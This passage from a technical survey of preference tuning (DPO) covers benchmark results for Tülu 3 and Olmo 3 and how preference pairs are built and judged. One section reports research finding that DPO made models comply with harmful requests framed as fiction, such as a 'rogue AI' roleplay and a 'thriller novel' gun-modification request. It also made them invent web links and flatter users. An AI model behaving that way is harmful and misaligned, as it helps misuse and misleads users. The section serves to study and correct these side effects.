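| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
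| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

After DPO, the chat score rose by about 20 points at all three model sizes, but safety fell. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved substantially at mathematics and at following precise instructions. These gains were mostly smaller in the larger models, and the largest model's MATH score fell.

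Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both start from the same pretrained models. Scores again rise at each stage, from SFT to DPO to verifiable-reward training.

| Test | Think 7B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
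| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

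For Think 7B, DPO produced all of the improvement on LiveCodeBench and most of it on AIME 2025. It slightly lowered the IFEval score, which rose by 12 points in later training, when a program rewarded the model for following instructions.

Later training can also undo a gain. Think 32B scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO. Its score fell to 74.2 after verifiable-reward training, then to 69.1 after a longer run of the same training, released as Olmo 3.1. The longer run greatly improved the model's mathematics and instruction following, so Ettinger and colleagues had good reason to accept the loss.

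### Fourteen datasets under one algorithm

The developers had already selected the preference data behind the results above. To see how much the choice of data matters, Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 14 datasets, two of which were versions of UltraFeedback scored in different ways. The "overall" version uses a single GPT-4 rating for each answer, while the "fine-grained" version averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness.

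| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
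| Capybara | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| None (SFT model) | 0 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
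| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Most of these datasets barely helped. Three lowered the average score, and another three raised it by only 0.1 points. Preference tuning on this data changed how the model used its knowledge but added little to it. The best runs gained more than 8 points in truthfulness and in instruction following, while every model scored between 54.7 and 55.7 on factual knowledge.

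The averages span 9.5 points, while the mean difference between PPO and DPO is 0.7 points. Comparing these figures exaggerates the importance of data, because the first is the gap between the extremes of 14 runs and the second is a mean. Much of the range also comes from the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which hurt safety badly, but without them it is still 4.8 points, almost seven times the gap between algorithms. The two versions of UltraFeedback draw on the same pool of answers, and changing only how the ratings were turned into labels moved the average by 0.7 points, as much as changing the algorithm did.

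The number of preference pairs in a dataset is a poor predictor of how much it improves a model. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs. Within one dataset, more pairs sometimes helped. When Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 for their comparison of DPO with PPO, the DPO average fell from 57.8 to 56.7. The truthfulness score fell by 11 points, while coding and instruction following improved. The larger set also gave the model about eight times as many training steps, so the extra pairs may not explain its higher average.

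### Whether the gain is imitation

The best datasets contain answers from strong models, ratings from strong models, or both. Preference tuning might therefore be an indirect form of distillation (copying a better model). If so, SFT on the chosen answers should work just as well.

Ettinger and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) improved Olmo 3, while more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers made it worse. The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, an open model that averaged 83.2 on ten tests, and the rejected ones came from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The development version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 they started from averaged 70.3. DPO on the pairs raised this to 72.9, while extra SFT lowered it to 64.5 and reduced the model's score on every test. On AIME 2025, the starting model scored 58.8, the DPO copy 66.3, and the copy with extra SFT 52.8.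 They suspect that the chosen answers were worse than the examples the model had already seen during SFT, so it had nothing left to gain from imitating them. The small Zephyr experiment in 2023 had a similar result.

When given up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model also solved more problems at least once than the SFT model did. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model's existing good answers more frequent.

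These results rule out simple copying, but the model in training could still learn indirectly from a stronger model, because the pairs show how the better Qwen model's answers differ from the other's. A stricter test would use pairs in which neither answer came from a model better than the one in training.

A strong judge could also pass on its abilities through the labels. The 14-dataset comparison allows a rough check, because AlpacaFarm has both human and GPT-4 labels. The GPT-4 version scored 0.7 points higher, but it also had twice as many pairs. HelpSteer, labelled by people who rated several qualities separately, scored higher than either. A GPT-4 judge therefore isn't necessary for a gain, although the highest-scoring datasets used one.

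### Length, formatting and judged tests

Preference tuning tends to make answers longer, and LLM judges favour longer answers, so some of the improvement on chat tests could come from length rather than quality. The length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2 uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. All the AlpacaEval 2 scores in the stage tables are length-corrected, and they still rise sharply after DPO. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B went from 21.8 to 43.3, even though its developers had adjusted the preference pairs to encourage concise answers. Length alone can't explain gains this large unless the correction misses most of the judge's bias towards longer answers.

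One judged test can still dominate an average, so the table shows DPO's average gain with and without AlpacaEval 2, calculated from the individual test scores.

| Model | Gain from DPO, all tests | Gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 7.4 | 6.5 |
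| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 10.3 | 9.2 |

For Tülu 3 405B, almost all of the average gain came from AlpacaEval 2. On the other nine tests, small improvements roughly cancelled out the losses in mathematics and safety. Most of the Olmo 3 gains remain when AlpacaEval 2 is excluded, and a judge's bias towards long answers cannot affect whether a final answer in mathematics is correct.

The correction for length does nothing about formatting. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Olmo 3 post-training data and counted five features of its answers: bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. DPO increased their use. The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, then tried to stop the model from learning these habits. In one method, reward shaping, they replaced the reward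 $r$ with

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ is a detector's score for the unwanted feature and λ sets the strength of the correction. In DPO, they applied this to the implicit reward. Another method, token filtering, left the tokens that a detector had flagged out of training.

Both methods could bring formatting back to about the SFT model's level with little loss of accuracy on a general set of benchmarks, although the results depended on the detector. The accuracy gains from DPO therefore don't seem to require the extra formatting. This doesn't settle how much of a judge's preference would remain without that formatting, which is an important question for AlpacaEval. The formatting habits were also hard to separate, since targeting one, such as bold text, often reduced the use of tables and emoji as well.

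### Whether a weak starting model inflates the gain

A poor SFT model leaves more for the next stage to fix. In Olmo 3, DPO added about 2 points to the Think models and 7 to 10 to the Instruct models. On MATH, Instruct 7B started at 65.1 and gained 14.5 points, while Think 7B started at 94.4 and lost 2. The Think models had already been trained on more than two million examples with written-out reasoning, and they can reason at length when tested. A different SFT stage could probably have taught the Instruct models some of what they learned from DPO.

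Tülu 3 fits this pattern too, since DPO's average gain was smaller for stronger models. But room for improvement doesn't fully explain the gains, because DPO helped Instruct 32B more than Instruct 7B, even though the 32B model had a higher average after SFT. On LiveCodeBench, the larger model gained 14 points and the smaller one lost 1. A larger model may be able to learn more from the same kind of pairs.

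For a developer, the useful baseline is the best SFT model they could build with the same budget, and none of these stage tables includes one. The Olmo 3 experiment comes closest, since extra SFT on the available answers made the model worse while DPO made it better.

### What else the pairs teach

Preference tuning can reinforce any trait that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, even one the developers didn't mean to reward. Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict these side effects before training. They worked mainly with Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference data, which contains about 260,000 pairs according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*.

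Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or discussing religion. The procedure had four steps:

1. They ran both answers in every pair through the SFT model and recorded which features became active.
2. They grouped features that tended to appear together, and grouped pairs whose answers involved similar concepts.
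3. For each group of pairs, they calculated how much more often a set of features appeared in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset. This removes general differences, such as chosen answers being longer.
4. They trained the model with DPO, had the old and new checkpoints answer prompts from Dolci, and compared the actual changes with the predictions.

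The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much different features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58 per cent. Those groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to have a clear effect. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate for users whose requests differ from Dolci's prompts.

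In four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Bhalla and colleagues confirmed the prediction that DPO would make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so DPO had made them less inclined to refuse in general. This may explain why the safety average for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B barely changed. In an average that counts both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, a gain in the second can offset a loss in the first.

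Goodfire traced some of the change to pairs that use a fictional setting to justify the request. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find someone who can supply a substance discreetly. The chosen answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, a model that had declined to explain an illegal gun modification "for a thriller novel" tried to help.

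Other side effects were much narrower. After DPO, the Llama model gave more web links when users asked about sensitive topics, and almost all of them were invented. It also praised users who sent nonsensical theories of physics. Its results on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, whereas the Olmo 3 model became more sycophantic after DPO in a separate study that used different tests. Another cluster of pairs rewarded a crude and very specific genre of fan fiction about fish, which developers are unlikely to have tested for.

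Knowing a problem's cause was not always enough to fix it. Reward shaping restored refusals of harmful requests most consistently, while keeping much of DPO's gain in accuracy. The best fixes for the narrow behaviours reduced them on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial. Removing the fan fiction pairs did not fully stop the model from learning to write fan fiction. The researchers found a larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data, and suspect that other preference pairs amplified a tendency the model already had.

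Ai2 (2026) points out that this work depended on access to the individual pairs, the checkpoints and the training recipe. With only the finished model, the researchers could have measured its compliance with harmful requests but not traced that compliance to DPO or to particular answers.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* gives more direct evidence about the cause because Goodfire changed the data and trained the model again. When certain harmful requests included a distracting instruction, such as a word limit, OLMo 2 7B refused them after SFT but complied after DPO. Without the instruction, both checkpoints refused. Goodfire averaged the difference in internal activity between the complying and refusing answers, then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in a similar way.

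| Change to the 378,000 pairs before DPO | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 closest matches | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 generators | 84% |

Removing the matching pairs did not lower scores on GSM8K or IFEval, while swapping the labels slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Dropping four of the models that had written the answers worked best and did not lower the GSM8K score. Much of the harm therefore came from those models.

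## How preference pairs are made and added to

Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 were all trained on preference pairs from versions of one pipeline. Cui, Yuan and colleagues designed the pipeline for *UltraFeedback* (2023) because open projects couldn't afford large-scale human labelling and existing synthetic datasets covered too few kinds of request. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, collected four answers to each, and had GPT-4 write more than a million pieces of feedback. Later developers have replaced most of the pipeline's parts but kept its overall structure.

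### One prompt through the pipeline

A developer might start with the prompt "Give a ten-year-old three reasons why bread rises, in one sentence each," which may come from the SFT data, logs of real conversations or another model. The developer should first check it against the benchmarks, because public prompt collections often overlap with them. Lambert and colleagues found that one popular coding collection overlapped with 70.7 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, and that a large set of chat logs overlapped with 46.5 per cent of AlpacaEval. They also removed UltraFeedback's TruthfulQA prompts and those taken from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had not agreed to this use. The cleaned set had 41,635 prompts.

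The code then draws four models at random from a pool. UltraFeedback's pool had 17, ranging from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model family so that good and bad answers would often share a style, and style alone wouldn't predict the label. To vary the answers further, they gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty. Tülu 3's pool had 22 newer models, and for some prompts one of the answers came from Tülu 3's own SFT model.

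A judge, GPT-4o in Tülu 3, rates each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three correct reasons | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: five correct reasons | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| C: three reasons, one of them false | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.50 |
| D: one long, muddled paragraph | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

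Answer A has the highest mean, so the code marks it as chosen. It then picks the rejected answer at random from B, C and D. Pairing A with B mostly teaches the model to give the number of reasons requested, while pairing A with C teaches it to get the facts right. With equal weights, B ranks above C, although a user who insisted on three reasons might disagree.

For each aspect, Cui and colleagues put all four answers into one request so that GPT-4 would hold them to the same standard. They also collected a single overall score for each answer, in separate requests. On human comparisons not used in training, the reward model trained with aspect ratings predicted the human choice 65.2 per cent of the time, against 62.0 per cent for the one trained with overall scores. Rating the aspects separately may be more precise, or GPT-4 may just be more consistent when it sees the answers side by side.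 Either could also explain the 0.7 points that Tülu 2 gained from aspect ratings.

The finished pair doesn't include the ratings. DPO would treat A against B, with a gap of 0.75, exactly like A against D, with a gap of 2.5. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep the gap and subtract it inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(m - w\,g),$$

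where $m$ is the reward margin, $g$ is the rating gap and $w$ expresses how far the developer trusts the ratings. With $w = 0.2$, the loss subtracts 0.15 from the margin for A against B and 0.5 for A against D, so the policy has to separate A from D by 0.35 more to reach the same loss. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, this method had the highest average win rate of those that Viano and colleagues tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO included. LLM judges grade both tests, so shared tastes may inflate the result.

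### Ways to enlarge a set

A developer who wants more pairs can change the prompt, the answers or how the answers are combined. The examples below continue from the bread prompt.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| New prompts | Ask a model to write a question that a beekeeper might ask |
| New answers to an old prompt | Discard A to D and have four newer models answer |
| Further pairings of existing answers | Add B over C, B over D and C over D |
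| An added constraint | Append "Do not use any commas" and collect new answers |
| A relaxed constraint | Delete "in one sentence each" and use the resulting answer as the rejected one |

New prompts can come from real users or from a model. A model that writes one problem after another tends to repeat itself, so Lambert and colleagues gave it a different persona each time. The personas, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, came from a public collection of about 250,000. The model then wrote a maths problem, a coding problem or a set of precise instructions to suit the persona.

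New answers take as much work to generate and judge as the original ones, but existing answers can be paired in more ways without new ratings. Four answers can form six pairs, so the Tülu 3 team was able to expand UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. Training on the larger set didn't produce a better model.

To add constraints, the team took ordinary instructions from older SFT data, attached requirements of the kinds that IFEval tests, and ran the new prompts through the usual pipeline. This produced 65,530 prompts for the final mix. The judge picks the best of four answers, but even the best one can break the constraint. When the team generated more than 66,000 further pairs and checked the chosen answers with a program, only about 26,000, or roughly 40 per cent, met their constraints.

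Relaxing a constraint avoids this problem and needs no judge. The team began with a prompt and an answer written to satisfy all its constraints. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompt to loosen one constraint, so that a good answer to the new prompt would be a bad answer to the old one. For the bread prompt, the new answer might clearly explain three reasons in several sentences each. It is paired with the original answer as the rejected one, because it is fluent and helpful but has one known fault. The team made almost 20,000 pairs this way.

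Developers can also extend a prompt into a conversation. Ettinger and colleagues included 10,000 multi-turn prompts among the 260,000 in the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Half of the multi-turn prompts came from self-talk, in which a model writes both sides. *TurnWise* (2026) adds more conversations to the same data. In one version, GPT-4.1 writes the chosen answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes the rejected ones. In the other, a large Qwen model writes the chosen answers and a small one writes the rejected ones.

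### Tests of each step in Tülu 3

The team kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, but replaced the answers and labels with new ones from its pipeline. Models trained on the regenerated versions did better than models trained on the originals. Because the answers and labels changed together, the test can't separate their effects.

Newer judges and models don't always produce better preference pairs. When Ettinger and colleagues later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the pool of models again, the new pairs made the model worse. The updated pipeline helped only after they made sure the two answers in each pair clearly differed in quality. A pool made up entirely of strong models may produce four good answers, with only trivial differences for the judge to choose between.

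The choice of judge made little difference. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained a model on each set of labels. The benchmark averages were 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B's, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo's, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini's and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B's. Changing only the random seed in Tülu 3's SFT stage moved the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 0.3 points, so the first four judges are hard to tell apart. A team that prefers open models could use Llama 3.1 405B with almost no loss on these tests. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and convenient.

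Persona-based pairs helped only with following precise instructions. The maths and coding pairs didn't raise the scores they targeted and slightly lowered the overall average. Tülu 3's SFT stage had already used about 220,000 persona maths problems and 35,000 coding ones, so the model may have had little left to learn from more of them. Ettinger and colleagues still included many of these prompts in Olmo 3's preference data, with answers from a large and a small model.

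The relaxed-constraint pairs raised the IFEval score well above the baseline. The program-checked pairs with added constraints raised it by only one point, despite their cleaner labels. Using both gave the best IFEval score but a slightly lower overall average, so for the 8-billion-parameter model the team used the relaxed-constraint pairs and the unchecked version of the added-constraint pairs. It left the relaxed-constraint pairs out of the 70-billion-parameter model's mix.

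The team compared 100,000 new prompts with 100,000 that the model had already seen in SFT, and the new ones worked slightly better. With WildChat, however, adding only the prompts used in SFT worked better than adding both kinds. These differences are small, and the averages for the 14 data mixes the team reports range only from 60.5 to 62.3. All the changes together had a clearer effect. The final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 on the 70-billion-parameter one. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it.

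### Choosing two answers from hundreds

A developer who uses a reward model to score answers can sample hundreds per prompt from the model being trained. The usual rule, as in online DPO, is to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this rule eventually gives worse results as the number of samples grows. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score after DPO was 45.2 with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

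To find a better rule, they generated 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of their scores. They then picked seven answers per prompt: the highest- and lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs on either side of it. Seven answers can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of four models and trained 84 policies. A smaller run with 400 samples on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 23.8 before training, showed the same pattern.

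| Chosen answer | Lowest-scoring rejected | Mean − 2 SD | Mean − 1 SD | Mean | Mean + 1 SD | Mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 42.0 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 28.4 |
| Mean + 2 SD | 39.4 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 46.8 | 35.2 | – |

Training worked best when the rejected answer scored two standard deviations below the mean, rather than lowest of all. Pairs with similar scores did badly because the policy had difficulty distinguishing the two answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that wide gaps help mainly because the chosen answers in those pairs are better. In this table, though, changing only the rejected answer moves the score by up to 20 points.

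Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of the usual rule to overfitting. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They argue that the difference in reward becomes so large that the loss flattens out and leaves little to learn. This argument is not rigorous, because DPO's loss uses the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores. A simpler possible explanation is that the worst of 400 answers often has an obvious defect, so the policy learns little from avoiding it.

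Their practical recipe takes the best of all $n$ answers as chosen and the worst of 5 random ones as rejected. With it, scores rose on all four models as $n$ went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop at the last step for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for two SDs below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it is only about 1.2 SDs below on average, but in the table one SD works almost as well as two.

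Using 400 samples instead of 5 raised the score from 45.2 to 49.1 in the paper's own runs, a modest gain for 80 times as many samples. Other researchers had already reported 48.2 with 5 samples. For most teams, a few samples and a sensibly chosen rejected answer are enough.

Pairing the best answer with the worst can work well when the answers come from many different models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each UltraFeedback prompt, then chose pairs in various ways. They used DPO to train Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on each set of pairs. They also trained a reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains in points over the starting model.

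| How the pair was chosen | Answers to judge per prompt | Average of four tests | Without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Predicted gap, with random draws | 2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| Predicted gap, optimistic estimate | 2 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |
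| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

UltraFeedback's rule, which Tülu 3 kept, takes a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one, so it often pairs two answers of similar quality. For DPO, it did no better than picking two answers at random and ordering them by the judge's preference. Much of the other rules' advantage over it comes from AlpacaEval 2, but they still lead when that benchmark is excluded.

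The two methods based on predicted gaps avoid most of the judging. A small group of reward models predicts a score for each of the 30 answers and estimates its uncertainty. One method randomly draws two sets of plausible scores from these predictions, then picks the highest-scoring answer from one set and the lowest from the other. The other method picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in scores. The judge rates only the two chosen answers, and the reward models train on the result before the next batch. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's rule. The methods reduce only the judging, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

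Labelling by model size (the last row) needs no judge and gave the highest DPO average, but it produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the pairs, which always come from the same two models.

### Human and synthetic labels

UltraFeedback has four synthetic ratings for each of four answers to 64,000 prompts, or just over a million ratings. Few open projects could pay people for that many. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, the largest human-labelled dataset had 118,263 pairs, while UltraFeedback's ratings could yield 340,025 pairs. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback also matched human choices reasonably well, agreeing with people on 65 to 68 per cent of pairs in four human-labelled datasets, which is within the usual range for reward models.

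The judges' errors are systematic, so collecting more labels doesn't average them out. Besides the bias towards long answers, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes position bias, in which a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, and self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong judge's own answers may be better. It could affect both UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, since their judges, GPT-4 and GPT-4o respectively, each judged a pool that included their own answers.

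*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels attributing an answer to the judge itself or to another model also bias the judge's decision. Developers can avoid this by leaving such labels out of the request. They can deal with order bias by having the judge score each answer separately, as Melikidze and colleagues did, but then they lose the common standard that Cui and colleagues wanted when they had four answers rated together. To limit length bias, Ettinger and colleagues filtered part of their data so that the two answers in a pair differed by no more than 100 tokens. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) switches off position and length biases inside the judge model, which requires access to its weights.

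Judges also differ in their preferences. Of the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three favoured longer answers and one, from the Skywork family, did not. The paper warns that a judge's rate of agreement with people can hide such preferences. The near-identical averages in Tülu 3's test of five judges are weak evidence that those judges share the same preferences, because most of the benchmarks only check for correct answers.

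Human labels can be unreliable too. *Opening LLM Judges* treats them as a noisy target because they carry the biases of the people who wrote them, and the Chatbot Arena votes that made Tülu 2 less safe came from people. Even trained annotators can give unreliable labels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour their own model family, recruited three annotators with graduate training in language processing and excluded one for failing quality criteria set in advance. A team that can collect only a few hundred human labels could use them to check its judge's verdicts separately for long and short answers and for each generator, where a systematic bias would be easiest to see.

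## More prompts or more pairs per prompt

A developer can enlarge a preference dataset by collecting new prompts or by making more pairs from existing answers. New prompts take more work because each one needs new answers and ratings. The Tülu 3 team tried both, and only new prompts improved its models. This suggests that variety matters more than the number of pairs, although each new prompt also added a pair, so the test changed variety and number together.

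### Tülu 3's two tests

Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of adding new prompts by running DPO on preference sets of increasing size in which no prompt appeared twice. Larger sets gave noticeably higher scores on several benchmarks. Their final mixes were large by the standards of open models, with 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

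One test of re-pairing used the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with the same four answers to each, to make 64,000, 180,000 or 383,000 pairs. On average, the model trained on 383,000 pairs scored about the same as the one trained on 64,000. Scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a test of reasoning over short passages, fell slightly as the number of pairs grew.

The contents of the extra pairs help to explain this. The four answers to the bread prompt had mean ratings of 4.75, 4.00, 3.50 and 2.25. Four answers make six pairs, so 64,000 prompts would give 384,000 pairs, and the largest set contained almost all of them.

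| Pair | Rating gap | Where the gap comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | The ratings |
| B over C | 0.50 | The ratings |
| C over D | 1.25 | The ratings |
| A over C | 1.25 | 0.75 + 0.50 |
| B over D | 1.75 | 0.50 + 1.25 |
| A over D | 2.50 | 0.75 + 0.50 + 1.25 |

The three gaps between neighbours determine the other three. The reward margins DPO learns are also differences, so the policy's margin for A over D always equals the sum of its margins for A over B, B over C and C over D. Including the three non-neighbouring pairs changes how much weight training gives to each difference, but adds no new difference to learn.

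Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a set with one pair per prompt contains only one of the three independent differences, and adding the other two brought no visible gain. One likely reason is that all six pairs are about bread, so they teach the policy little about other requests. Another is that many of the added pairs have a mediocre chosen answer. Tülu 3's usual rule always chooses the highest-rated answer, which here is A, but in the full set A is the chosen answer in only three of the six pairs, and C, which gives a false reason why bread rises, is the chosen answer in one.

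Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, saw a similar pattern at a tiny scale. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. Each preference pair had Shakespeare's continuation as the chosen answer and the model's as the rejected one. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a continuation shares with the original. DPO on 65 pairs, each from a sonnet the model hadn't seen in SFT, raised the score by 0.28 points. They then kept up to five rejected attempts per sonnet, which gave 325 pairs from the same 65 prompts, but that run never improved on the SFT model.

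This is weak evidence. Feng and Yang scored the models on 12 poems, and the standard deviation when they sampled from the SFT model with 20 random seeds was also 0.28. All the pairs for a sonnet shared one chosen text, so the larger set added only more bad examples. It also made each pass over the data five times as long, which can lower scores on its own.

### Dataset size as a training setting

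Adding pairs also adds training, unless the developer cuts the number of passes over the data. A larger set therefore tends to move the policy further from the reference model, whatever the new pairs contain.

Ettinger and colleagues found that adding more pairs can do harm. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they varied the number of pairs made with the large and small Qwen models. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more pairs lowered the scores or left them flat. The score on AIME 2024 was still rising when the other two began to drop, so no single size was best for all three benchmarks. Early experiments with pairs labelled by a GPT judge showed similar trends.

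Olmo 3's preference data has about as many prompts as pairs, so the extra pairs probably came with new prompts. New prompts helped Tülu 3 in sets of a similar size or larger, so the best size evidently depends on the project. The two teams used different starting models and answers. It may also matter that answers from a single pair of Qwen models differ in much the same way in every example, since a policy could learn that difference early.

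Ettinger and colleagues tune dataset size together with the learning rate, since both control how far training goes. They try several combinations and keep the one that scores best on their development benchmarks. Anyone comparing two datasets of different sizes needs to do this tuning for each. Otherwise the smaller one may score higher only because training on it stopped sooner.

### UltraMix

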